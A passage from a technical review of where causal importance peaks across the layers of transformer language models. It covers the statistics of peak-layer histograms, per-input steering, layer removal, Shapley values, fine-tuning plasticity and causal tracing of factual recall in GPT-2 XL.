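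The ten-input sample has a dip of 0.05, the lowest possible value for ten points. The gaps between successive values shrink from 6 layers to 4, 2, 1 and 1 on the way up to layer 22 and then stay at 1, as expected from a single-peaked distribution. However, the dip test can reject unimodality but never confirm it, and ten inputs would rarely reveal a small second peak. The test also assumes a continuous quantity, whereas layer numbers are whole numbers. In a large sample, hundreds of inputs share each value, and these clumps can register as separate modes. One remedy is to add a random offset of up to half a layer to each value before running the test.

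### Why a late mode favours negative skew

The limited range of layers can by itself produce a tail towards the early layers. With layers numbered from 0 to 31, a mode at layer 22 leaves 22 layers below it and only nine above. The input that peaks at layer 8 in the sample is 14 layers below the mode, but no input could peak 14 layers above it because that would be layer 36.

Random error alone can create the skew. Suppose 70% of inputs peak at exactly layer 22, and measurement noise puts the peaks of the other 30% at layers drawn evenly from the whole stack. The misplaced peaks are no more likely to fall in early layers than in late ones, yet the skewness is −1.84. If the cluster were at layer 9, the same noise would give +1.84. In a histogram like this, the sign of the skewness gives no information beyond the mode.

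The limit makes negative skew likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, peaks at layers 20, 20, 20, 21, 22 and 30 have a mode above the midpoint but a skewness of about +1.6, because five of the peaks fall within layers 20 to 22 and the sixth is much later.

Anyone who argues that a special mechanism creates the early tail needs to show that the tail is longer than the limit and the noise would produce. A simple check is to count the peaks within equal distances on either side of the mode. In the ten-input sample, four inputs peak within nine layers below the mode at layer 22 and three peak within nine layers above it, so the sample is nearly balanced over that range, although its skewness is strongly negative.

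### Ties, outliers and pooled tasks

Every curve has a highest point, even one that is flat apart from noise. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched the residual stream from runs with a correct answer into runs with an incorrect one. The average effect was about zero at every depth in LLaMA-2 13B, and at or above full recovery at every depth in StableLM-2 1.6B. Neither model had a localised site, but selecting the layer with the largest effect would still have produced a peak for every input.

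Exact ties can also shift the histogram toward earlier layers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* limits its scores to between 0 and 1 before ranking the layers, so every layer that overshoots full recovery gets exactly 1. When several layers tie, common functions such as NumPy's argmax return the lowest-numbered one. Over many inputs, this rule would lengthen the early tail without any change in the model.

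Near-ties are more common and harder to spot. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) re-examined a reported link between model size and the depth at which a probe works best. The original result covered 11 models with peak layers at relative depths from 0.02 to 1.00. Resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the stack in the median case and 83% in the worst. Peak AUROC varied much less, from 0.675 to 0.873 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Because the top of the curve was almost flat, the study concluded that this design could not determine the depth of the peak. The result concerns what a probe can read, but a causal curve with a flat top would have the same problem.

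The peak layer is also less reliable when the sample is small. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for the layer of LLaVA-1.5 whose attention pattern best predicted whether the model would change its answer when asked to check it. In a pilot with 100 examples, layer 30 had the highest AUROC at 0.675, compared with 0.643 for layer 23. With 489 examples, layer 30 fell to 0.298, well below chance, and layer 23 rose to 0.796.

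Picking the best of many layers requires a statistical correction, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be high by luck. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied one in a study of how a language model uses demographic identity. It scored each layer by the average shift in the output relative to how much that shift varied between pairs of prompts. It then reversed the signs of the 12 pairs' shifts in all 4,096 possible combinations and recorded the highest score across the 32 layers each time. A layer passed only if its real score was unusually high compared with those maxima. In three cases, the layer with the largest raw shift failed while a layer with a smaller but more consistent shift passed. In one of these, involving race and religion, layer 7 failed with a shift of 0.0030 while layer 1 passed with a shift of 0.0010, though the paper reports that result with caution.

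A peak's position also doesn't show how large the effect is there. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that removing the directions linked to it had the largest effect at layer 22. That effect was 0.063 on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output. A histogram would count this peak the same as one near 1. Recording the size of each input's largest effect, and its margin over the second-largest, would let readers separate clear peaks from arbitrary ones.

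An input with huge effects can dominate the average curve, as input E did, but it counts only once in the histogram. An input with an unusual peak layer hardly changes the average curve if its effects are small, but it can dominate the histogram's skewness. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) shows how much one outlier can change such statistics, although it concerns individual learned features inside a model, not layers. Removing one feature out of 240 cut the ratio between two groups' variances in causal effect from 42.1 to 7.2 but left the ratio of their medians unchanged. The study recommends a jackknife curve, which shows how a statistic changes as the most extreme items are removed one by one. Applied to the ten-input sample, this procedure changed the skewness from −1.26 to −0.95 and then to −0.33.

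Pooling tasks can create a skew that no single task has. Suppose the peak layers for two tasks follow symmetrical bell curves, the first centred on layer 22 and the second on layer 12, both with a standard deviation of 4. If 80% of the inputs come from the first task, the pooled distribution has a single peak just below layer 22 and a skewness of −0.53, so it looks like one process with a tail towards the earlier layers. If the standard deviations were 2, two separate peaks would be visible and the skewness would be −1.07.

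*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) shows how a pooled distribution could hide a difference between two groups. It divided the attention heads that models use for two-step reasoning questions by whether they mattered more for the intermediate answer or the final one. The median head was at layer 23 in the first group and layer 31 in the second. When the study shuffled the group labels many times, a gap that large appeared with a probability of 0.016. The two groups overlapped a good deal, so a single histogram of all the heads might well have had one broad peak. The study also plotted each group as a smooth curve, with a smoothing width of 2.2 layers. A narrower width produces more bumps and a wider one merges real peaks, so a smooth plot alone can't establish how many modes there are.

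### The shapes that studies have found

Little published evidence shows that histograms of peak layers are both unimodal and negatively skewed. Papers that plot the peak layer for each input usually describe the histogram's shape in words, without reporting skewness or testing for unimodality, and the shapes vary.

The closest match comes from multimodal models, which take images as well as text. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors from images with and without a given concept. It added each vector at one layer at a time while the model described a different image, then measured how similar the description was to the concept. For each sample, it recorded the layer with the highest similarity. The steering tests used about 5,000 samples covering four kinds of concept.

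For abstract concepts such as justice or danger, the best layers for steering the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models clustered near the end of the network. Deng and colleagues call this distribution "heavily right-skewed", apparently because the bulk of the histogram is on the right, but the standard term is negatively skewed, because the tail is on the left. The late clustering only partly fits the claim that the peak is in the upper-middle layers, since the peak here was in the final layers. Even at the best layer, steering towards abstract concepts succeeded in only 30% of cases in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one, so many of the individual peaks may come from curves with no strong effect at any layer.

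The best layers for the other three kinds of concept were distributed differently. Those for emotions were concentrated in the middle of the network, and those for visual styles were spread broadly across it. Entities (physical objects such as a cat or an apple) had two peaks, at layers 19 and 33. A researcher who tested only one kind of concept could have reported a middle peak, a late peak, two peaks or hardly any peak. The distributions were similar in the two Gemma models but varied considerably between model families, so pooling models would cause the same problem as pooling tasks.

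To find out why entities had two peaks, Deng and colleagues split the samples into those that peaked at layer 19 and those that peaked at layer 33. Neither the object names nor the concept vectors fell into separate groups by meaning, but the similarity curves differed. Samples with the earlier peak had high similarity in the middle layers and then fell sharply, while those with the later peak kept rising towards the end. Deng and colleagues take this as proof that the two peaks aren't noise. But they had sorted the samples by where they peaked, so the two averages would have differed at layers 19 and 33 even if every peak were due to chance. A stronger test would be to repeat the sweep with new images of the same objects and check whether each object kept its peak.

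The strength of the intervention also affected the result. With vectors at five times their normal strength, steering often succeeded in the middle layers but broke the model's output in the final layers, so the success rate followed an inverted U over depth. An experimenter who used only strong vectors could therefore find a peak before the final layers just because late layers are more easily disrupted.

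The best evidence on how peak layers vary between inputs in text-only models comes from Gadgil and colleagues, who found the best steering layer for each input in 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The sets covered traits such as narcissism and openness, and behaviours such as accepting a change of goals. The best layers ranged over the early, middle and late parts of both models tested.

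The best fixed layer in these experiments is the one where average steerability peaks, so it can be compared directly with each input's best layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the best fixed layer across the 13 sets was most often 11 or 13, at relative depths of 0.34 and 0.41. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40, it was most often 21 or 31, at 0.53 and 0.78. The average curve therefore usually peaked below the midpoint in Llama and above it in Qwen. An individual input's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. This spread is why choosing the layer separately for each input improved steerability so much.

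Gadgil and colleagues construct a very small model that shows how the same steering method can work best at different layers for different inputs. The model's state is a pair of numbers, and between layers 1 and 2 the model replaces any negative number with zero. The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. A score measures how desirable the output is, and without steering it is 1 for both inputs below.

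- The first input has the state (1, −32) at layer 1. Steering there gives (2, −38), which becomes (2, 0) at layer 2, and the score rises to 3. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 4), and the score falls to 0.
- The second input has the state (1, 16). Steering at layer 1 gives (2, 10), and the score falls to 0. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 20), and the score rises to 6.

For the first input, the step that removes negative numbers blocks a harmful side effect of steering at layer 1. The step has no effect on the second input, whose state is positive. Real models contain many such nonlinear steps, so the best layer probably differs between inputs.

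Near-ties account for some of the scatter. In the examples that Gadgil and colleagues used for training, an average of 24 of Llama's 32 layers and 35 of Qwen's 40 were best for at least one input. In one set, four layers were each best for only one example. The choice between the top few layers often mattered little, and on average an input's second- or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer. When they relabelled each input with whichever of its three best layers was most often the best across the set, the average number of layers labelled best fell to 15 in Llama and 25 in Qwen. For Llama on the questions about changing goals, it fell from 21 to 8.

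Some of the remaining variation between inputs is predictable. A small network that predicted the best layer from the text of the prompt achieved higher steerability than the fixed layer, 1.50 against 1.26 in Llama and 1.68 against 1.49 in Qwen.

In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) report a histogram of peak layers that is high at both ends. They compared GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 with brain scans of people listening to stories. As part of this work, they calculated conductance, a gradient-based estimate of how much of a word's influence on the next-word prediction passes through a given layer. They calculated it for the MLP sublayers over a moving window of ten words, then averaged each word's values across all the windows that contained it. The layer with the highest average was that word's dominant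 layer.

In all three models, the dominant layers were mostly early or late, with few in the middle. The early and late peaks seem to have different causes. Early layers responded differently to different types of word, while the last layer's conductance was concentrated almost entirely on the most recent word in the window, whatever that word was. The late peak reflects position more than meaning, because a word with low conductance in the earlier layers could have the last layer as its dominant one just by being the most recent word in one of the windows.

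This is evidence against a universal upper-middle peak, but not a direct test of one. Conductance is an estimate, not an intervention, and Rahimi and colleagues counted input words, whereas a histogram of peak layers normally counts whole prompts. Ten words is also a very short context for a language model. In a longer one, a smaller share of the words would be close to the prediction, and the last layer's share could change.

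Other work examines how many layers have large effects rather than which layer has the largest. *LLMSCAN* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2025) skipped each layer in turn and recorded the drop in the logit of the first answer token. It compared truthful answers with instructed lies in two Llama 2 models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. When Llama-2-7B was asked for the capital of the Roman Republic and answered "Rome", a few layers had much larger effects than the rest. When it was instructed to lie and answered "Paris", the effects were more even across the layers.

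Violin plots of the layer effects showed the same general contrast for a larger set of questions, except that Llama 3.1 also had some layers with very large effects when it lied. A violin plot is a smoothed histogram drawn symmetrically around an axis. The axis here is effect size, not depth, so the plot would look the same if the dominant layers moved from the bottom of the network to the top. Skewness in such a plot therefore does not indicate a tail towards the early layers.

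If a lying answer has a flatter profile, small fluctuations can more easily change which layer ranks first. The peaks for lies would then probably scatter more widely in a histogram, even if the model relied on the same layers for lies and truthful answers. The instruction to lie also changes the prompt as well as the answer, so some of the difference between the profiles may come from processing the instruction.

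## Where importance lies when layers are removed

When layers are deleted from trained models, the largest losses usually come from removing the first layer or two, and sometimes losses rise again near the output. Removing most single layers in between makes little difference, so these experiments give little support to a general peak in the upper-middle layers. The main exceptions are tasks in which the model writes out a long answer, where the critical layers can lie near the midpoint, well above it, or at several separate depths.

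### Fragile ends and a robust middle

Lad and colleagues tested eight models, four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They skipped each layer in one run and swapped it with the next layer in another. Away from the first and last layers, a single skip or swap left 72–95% of the models' top predictions unchanged. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than skipping one, so the order of neighbouring layers seems to matter less than their presence.

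Both changes to the first layer left the model spreading its probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues argue that this layer is an extension of the embedding, because it converts raw token vectors into the form all later layers read. Without it, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. If that is right, the huge first-layer score largely reflects a breakdown in the later layers and is a poorer measure of what the first layer contributes to a particular answer. The experiment also used zero ablation, and mean ablation might well give a smaller score.

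Results for the last layers are less consistent. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive as tampering with the first in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions largely stayed the same.

To explain the pattern, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages:

1. Detokenization, in the first layers. Attention heads combine nearby tokens into whole words and names. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece.
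2. Feature engineering, up to about the midpoint. These layers build up information about meaning in context.
3. Prediction ensembling, from about the midpoint. MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the logit-lens distribution narrows. These "prediction neurons" are densest at about 85% of depth.
4. Residual sharpening, in the last layers. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens come to outnumber the prediction neurons, and the MLP outputs grow.

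Some of the evidence for the later stages is experimental. Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice and found that the final predictions became sharper if the block came from the second half of the network. They describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, and the stages as averages that individual tokens may not follow.

Prediction ensembling covers much the same layers as the supposed upper-middle peak, yet deleting one of those layers does little. Lad and colleagues suggest that this is due to redundancy, with many neurons across several layers promoting the same token, so the prediction survives the loss of any one layer. A region can therefore have low removal scores and still contribute a lot to the prediction, as long as no single layer in it is indispensable.

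Shapley values, which account for some of these interactions, are still highest near the bottom of the network. Zhang and colleagues calculated them for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which replaces each MLP with a set of alternative "expert" networks. They averaged the results over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The three highest-ranked sublayers accounted for 29.1% of the total in Llama 3 8B, 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral. If all 64 sublayers in Llama 3 8B contributed equally, any three would account for less than 5%.

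Zhang and colleagues call these sublayers cornerstone layers. In both Llama models, the first two are the attention and MLP sublayers of layer 0. The third is the MLP sublayer of layer 1 in the 8B model and of layer 3 in the 70B model. For Mixtral, the paper's text and table differ on whether the third is in layer 1 or layer 3. Removing a single cornerstone sublayer often reduced a model to random guessing, while removing any other sublayer lowered performance only slightly.

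Research on pruning had already suggested that deeper layers were more expendable. Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of consecutive layers across which the residual stream changed least, then repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. They could remove up to half the layers in some models before accuracy on question-answering benchmarks fell sharply. But fine-tuning lets the remaining layers adapt, so the result shows how many layers a repaired model needs, which may be far fewer than the original model used.

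A trained model can depend heavily on layers that its architecture could almost do without. In *CascadeFormer*, Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) trained a 16-layer model with about 1.2 billion parameters and removed its least important layers without any repair. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, rose from 17.9 to 59.8 with four layers removed and to 912 with eight removed. But a 12-layer model that they trained from scratch reached 18.8, only slightly worse than the full model.

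### How the task and the scoring move the result

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* isolated the effect of scoring by using the same questions for each scoring method. It removed the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The earliest layers mattered most under likelihood scoring, but deeper layers also mattered when the models wrote their answers.

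Under likelihood scoring, the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B also mattered most on several other tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing a later one lowered it by almost nothing or raised it slightly. When the task was to look up a value stored under a key in the prompt, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, and removing any other layer had hardly any effect.

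Under the same scoring, the largest losses on multiple-choice mathematics were only 0.06 to 0.08, but they were spread over more layers, extending into the middle ones. The kind of problem therefore seems to have some effect apart from the scoring method, although losses this small are weak evidence about any particular layer.

The contrast was much sharper on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that the models had to solve in writing. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy by more than half of the available points in the worst cases. Their relative depths are 0.17, 0.64 and 0.97, so only layer 23 is in the upper-middle band. A few attention heads were responsible for much of layer 35's effect.

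According to the study's summary, reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, but the results for Llama-3.1-8B fit that description poorly. In both the ordinary model and a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, removing shallow and middle layers caused the worst losses on GSM8K, of 0.6 or more. The deeper layers mainly helped stabilise the answer.

The removal result closest to an upper-middle peak also comes from tests on math problems. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and 500 harder ones from MATH500. Accuracy fell most at layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, a relative depth of 0.82, and at layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama, or 0.47 and 0.56. Removing any one of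 these layers cut accuracy by 60–80% from the baseline.

The same layers stayed critical across problem categories, levels of difficulty, and four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the pattern forms during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and persists through later training.

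There were no comparable layers for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10–30%. The models wrote their answers on this test too, so having to write an answer does not by itself create critical layers. The difference may be the number of steps that have to go right. A wrong intermediate result can ruin a mathematics solution, whereas a trivia answer is usually a single name or phrase.

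Sample answers suggest that the critical layers may serve arithmetic more than reasoning in general. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote a fluent, sensibly ordered solution to a problem about reading speed, but it calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama gave 20 ÷ 8 as 4. These are only two examples, and sorting many errors by type would be a better test.

In Qwen's layer 23, attention and the MLP both contributed to the loss. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP alone did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did very little.

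To investigate why certain layers are critical, Nepal and colleagues clustered the token vectors of a long prompt at every layer and compared the clusters with those at layer 0. For mathematics, the similarity dropped sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, which is where the critical layers are. For trivia, it hardly changed. They treat this as exploratory because each comparison used a single prompt made of many joined questions.

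These results do not show a clean upper-middle peak even for mathematics, because the earliest layers mattered too. Removing layer 1 of Qwen, or either of the first two layers of Llama, left the model unable to produce coherent text. An experimenter could reasonably count that as an ordinary loss of accuracy, and might then find that importance peaks at the bottom of the network for most inputs. It would also be reasonable to exclude those layers because they support language in general, which would put the peak at a relative depth of 0.82 in Qwen and near the midpoint in Llama.

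### Harder problems and longer conversations

Written mathematics differs from multiple-choice questions in difficulty and length as well as scoring. If harder problems made a model use more of its layers, a study based on easy questions would understate the importance of deeper layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested whether harder problems do so in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 28 to 64 layers.

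Effective depth is the point where a model seems to stop building new features and start refining its prediction. Hu and colleagues estimated it in three ways, using methods adapted from Csordás and colleagues:

- The cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream is negative when the layer partly erases what is there and positive when it reinforces it. Effective depth is where the average changes from negative to positive.
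- The KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output shrinks as the prediction settles. Effective depth is where it falls below half of its maximum.
- The five most likely tokens under the logit lens come to match the final five. Effective depth is where the overlap first exceeds 0.3.

The first measure placed the change between 56% and 75% of total depth in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Its relative depth stayed roughly the same in larger models, so they had more layers both before and after it. It also changed little when models were trained for long written reasoning or given harder problems. The tasks ranged from HellaSwag to the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition.

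The other two measures gave later values, mostly between 0.75 and 0.97. The KL measure was unstable for one 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tasks.

The range from 0.56 to 0.75 falls inside the upper-middle band, but it marks a change in the kind of work layers do, not a peak in causal importance. When Hu and colleagues skipped layers at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, layers in the second half of the network had much less influence than those in the first half.

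The test itself produces part of that decline. A skipped layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. A late layer has few layers above it, so it has few chances to influence other positions, however much it matters for predicting the next token at its own position.

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, report that the decline weakens when a model works as an agent, alternating between reasoning, using tools and reading the results. They recorded multi-turn tasks in research, coding and table analysis, then skipped layers at different turns. In a coding task with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which has 48 layers, the first turn gave the familiar U-shaped profile. By the fourth turn, layers from about 10 to 45 had a much larger effect on later predictions.

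The same shift appeared in two separate sets of tasks. It also appeared when Qwen3 processed conversations that another model, Minimax, wrote, so it does not depend on the model processing text in its own style. Cui and Luo attribute the shift to the growing complexity of the task.

Length is an equally plausible cause, because the prompt grows with each turn. Cui and Luo did not compare later turns with equally long prompts that required no planning. Their maps of how layers depend on one another also record the largest change at any token position, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of positions. For example, the largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the largest of 1,000 averages about 3.2. Padding the first turn with irrelevant text to the length of the fourth would help separate the two causes.

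The agent study's results match those of Hu and colleagues in one respect. In the Qwen3 models, effective depth hardly varied with the type of task, and the cosine measure put it at 0.40 to 0.42 for all three types. In GLM-4.5-Air, however, the same measure gave 0.28 for research and 0.74 for coding and tables.

### Training models with MLPs in only some layers

Removing layers from a finished model disrupts computations that developed around them. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* by training models from scratch with MLP sublayers in only part of the network. Unlike ablation, which measures how much a finished model relies on each part, their experiment tests where a model can make the best use of MLPs.

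They kept attention in every layer but put MLPs only in a block of consecutive layers at the start, middle or end. The block covered between 10% and 90% of the layers, and they widened its MLPs to keep the total number of parameters the same. They trained these models with 12, 24 and 40 layers and compared each with a standard model of the same size and depth, averaging the relative improvement over six tasks.

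Concentrating the MLPs in 10–30% of the layers usually made performance worse, but many models with MLPs in 70–90% of the layers beat the standard design. Placing them in the middle 70% of layers improved performance at every depth, by an average of 3.8% at 12 layers, 1.8% at 24 and 3.4% at 40. In a larger model with 1.2 billion parameters and 40 layers, placing them in the middle improved performance by 1.3%, compared with 0.7% at the start and 0.5% at the end.

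Ikeda and colleagues then used these results to calculate an importance score for each layer. Whenever a configuration did worse than the standard model, they divided the drop in performance equally among the layers without MLPs. For example, one 40-layer model with no MLPs in its first 20 layers did 2.04% worse, so each of those layers scored 0.102 for that configuration. They then averaged each layer's scores over all the configurations in which it had no MLP.

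| Layers in the model | Layers with above-average importance | As relative depth | Direction in which importance leans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 3–10 | 0.25–0.83 | Somewhat late |
| 24 | 7–18 | 0.29–0.75 | Nearly central, slightly late |
| 40 | 5–28 | 0.13–0.70 | Early |

The central hump in these scores comes partly from the method. Central layers lose their MLPs only in configurations that keep at most half of the MLPs, and these tended to do badly. Layers at the ends also lose theirs in configurations that keep 70% or 90%, which often did well. Central layers would therefore score higher even if position made no difference.

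The shift with depth is more informative, though, because the method would not skew the scores toward either end of the model. A direct comparison of the trained models also supports this shift. Among the five best configurations, none with 12 or 24 layers had its MLPs at the start, and none with 40 layers had them at the end.

The cause of the shift is uncertain. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that in a deep network, attention has already mixed in so much context by the middle that MLPs there have less to work with. But their smaller 40-layer model was also narrower than the 24-layer one, with vectors of 992 numbers instead of 1,280, so depth was not the only difference. The shift toward early layers also looks modest, because in the larger 40-layer model the middle block did best and the starting block was only slightly ahead of the final one.

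### Layers a model relies on and layers that fine-tuning changes

Some researchers rank layers by how much their weights change in fine-tuning, which can give nearly the reverse of the order found by removal. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measured both on the same models. They define a layer's necessity as the rise in the model's loss when they bypass it, and its plasticity as how much fine-tuning changes its weights. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights fixed.

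In Qwen3-8B, necessity spiked sharply at layer 0, while plasticity was concentrated near the last layers. Abbes and colleagues compared the two rankings of layers using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation across tasks was negative in every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters.

Layer 0 accounted for about 62% of the total necessity in transformers, so it alone might have produced the negative correlation. Leaving it out moved the correlations towards zero, but all stayed negative. The result also held when Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

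In the two largest transformers, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was close to zero. Necessity was still concentrated in the early layers, but plasticity had a second cluster there. Removing early layers therefore still did the most damage in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The result was different for state-space models, which carry information forward in a state that they update at each token, without using attention. The correlation was positive in all four sizes of Mamba, the best-known family. In one of them, plasticity peaked in the middle of the network and necessity was highest at the two ends, with considerable overlap. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a larger model of the same type, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.02.

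Zamba2-2.7B combines the two designs, with 45 Mamba blocks and nine blocks that include attention. Its overall correlation was only +0.05. The attention blocks made up 16.7% of the layers and received 36.3% of the LoRA changes, but accounted for only 10.4% of the necessity. This suggests that attention is involved in the split, although the evidence comes from a single model with one ratio of Mamba to attention blocks.

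The distinction matters for fine-tuning. Abbes and colleagues trained a small set of layers on one task and then on another. In transformers, training the most plastic layers multiplied perplexity on the original task by an average of 3.24, compared with 2.33 for the least plastic. In state-space models the figures were 2.11 and 2.00, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who took "important" to mean "plastic" would therefore train the layers where a transformer was most likely to forget the first task.

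### Explanations for early importance

Abbes and colleagues trace early necessity to the number of layers that process each contribution. If layer l's contribution c(l) is small, removing it changes the loss by approximately the size of

∂loss/∂h(L) · [I + J(L−1)] … [I + J(l+1)] · c(l)

Here I is the identity matrix, representing the unchanged residual stream, and J(k) describes how layer k's contribution responds to a small change in its input. An early layer's contribution passes through many of the bracketed factors, while the last layer's passes through none. Each factor can amplify, shrink or cancel the contribution, so the formula allows an early peak but doesn't guarantee one.

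They also derive a lower limit on the share of necessity in the first half of a transformer:

κ / [κ + L(1 + β)^L]

The constant β limits how strongly a layer can respond to a change in its input, and κ is roughly the ratio of the first layer's contribution to those of the others. The theorem's guarantee is very weak at realistic depths. With 32 layers and β = 0.1, κ would have to be about 676 to guarantee that even half of the necessity was in the early layers. The measured concentration at layer 0 is much better evidence than the theorem.

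Abbes and colleagues attribute much of the early concentration to the input entering a transformer's residual stream only once, at the bottom. They list as an open prediction that adding the embedding again at every layer should weaken the negative correlation between necessity and plasticity. If the correlation stayed strongly negative, their explanation would be wrong about the role of the input.

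Ahmad and colleagues look instead at training. A network learns from gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Let g(l) be the gradient at the input to layer l. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream,

g(l) = g(L) + Σ J(k)ᵀ g(k+1), summed over k = l to L − 1

In a model with L layers, the gradient at the input to layer l is the sum of L − l + 1 terms, one directly from the output and one through each layer from l upward. Ahmad and colleagues call this number the gradient fan-in. In an eight-layer model, it falls from 9 at layer 0 to 2 at layer 7. They argue that late layers learn less because their gradients combine fewer distinct signals.

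To test this, Ahmad and colleagues added up the size of each layer's gradients over training and compared the totals with the damage from removing each layer afterwards. The Spearman correlation was 0.62 in the 16-layer language model and 0.83 in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that also has residual connections. It was 0.99 in LayerSkip, a design that trains early layers to make their own predictions. They give the LayerSkip figure less weight because the extra training signal goes directly to the early layers.

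Rescaling the gradients during training so that they were the same size in every layer made the late layers less important. This counts against the idea that late layers matter little because their gradients are too small.

In the other experiment, an eight-layer model ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times, reusing the same weights. This raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20, and they became more important than the early ones. But removing a layer that runs several times also removes more of the model's computation, which could do more damage even if gradients had nothing to do with it. The result is therefore consistent with the fan-in account but doesn't rule out this other explanation.

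Fan-in also cannot explain the whole removal profile. It falls by the same amount at every layer, so in an eight-layer model the first layer has 9 terms and the second has 8. That difference is far too small to explain why removing only the first layer can destroy a model's output. The last layer always has the lowest fan-in, yet in some models it is among the most damaging to disturb. At most, fan-in explains a gradual decline across the layers between the first and last.

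## Where importance lies when activations are patched

Removal experiments show which layers a model needs, while patching experiments show, more narrowly, the layer and token at which the difference between two particular prompts affects the answer. Patching peaks are in the network's interior more often than removal peaks are. Some are in the upper-middle layers and others are well below them, depending on the token position, the component and the task.

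### Two sites in factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could already complete. One such fact would be "The Space Needle is in downtown", completed with "Seattle". Causal tracing is activation patching in the restoring direction. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the residual stream at one token in one layer at a time and measured how far the probability rose.

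Restoring a single state helped recover the prediction at two sites. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the high layers, was expected, because restoring the final state at that position always brings back the full prediction. The early site, at the last token of the subject, was a new discovery. The effect there peaked at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.31. The main text gives its size as 8.7 percentage points out of a possible 18.6, but the appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.

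The effect of restoring the subject's last token can peak between the first and last layers because many subjects have more than one token. In "Space Needle", for example, restoring only "Needle" at the first layer leaves "Space" corrupted. The state at "Needle" becomes more useful in later layers as attention brings in information from "Space". It then becomes less useful in the higher layers because fewer layers remain to pass that information to the end of the prompt.

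Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention sublayers separately. Restoring one sublayer at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive ones. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17 (0.35), while attention reached only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its best window, centred on layer 32 (0.67), raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

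That attention peak is the only upper-middle peak in the experiment. Its window covers layers 28 to 37 (relative depths from 0.58 to 0.77).

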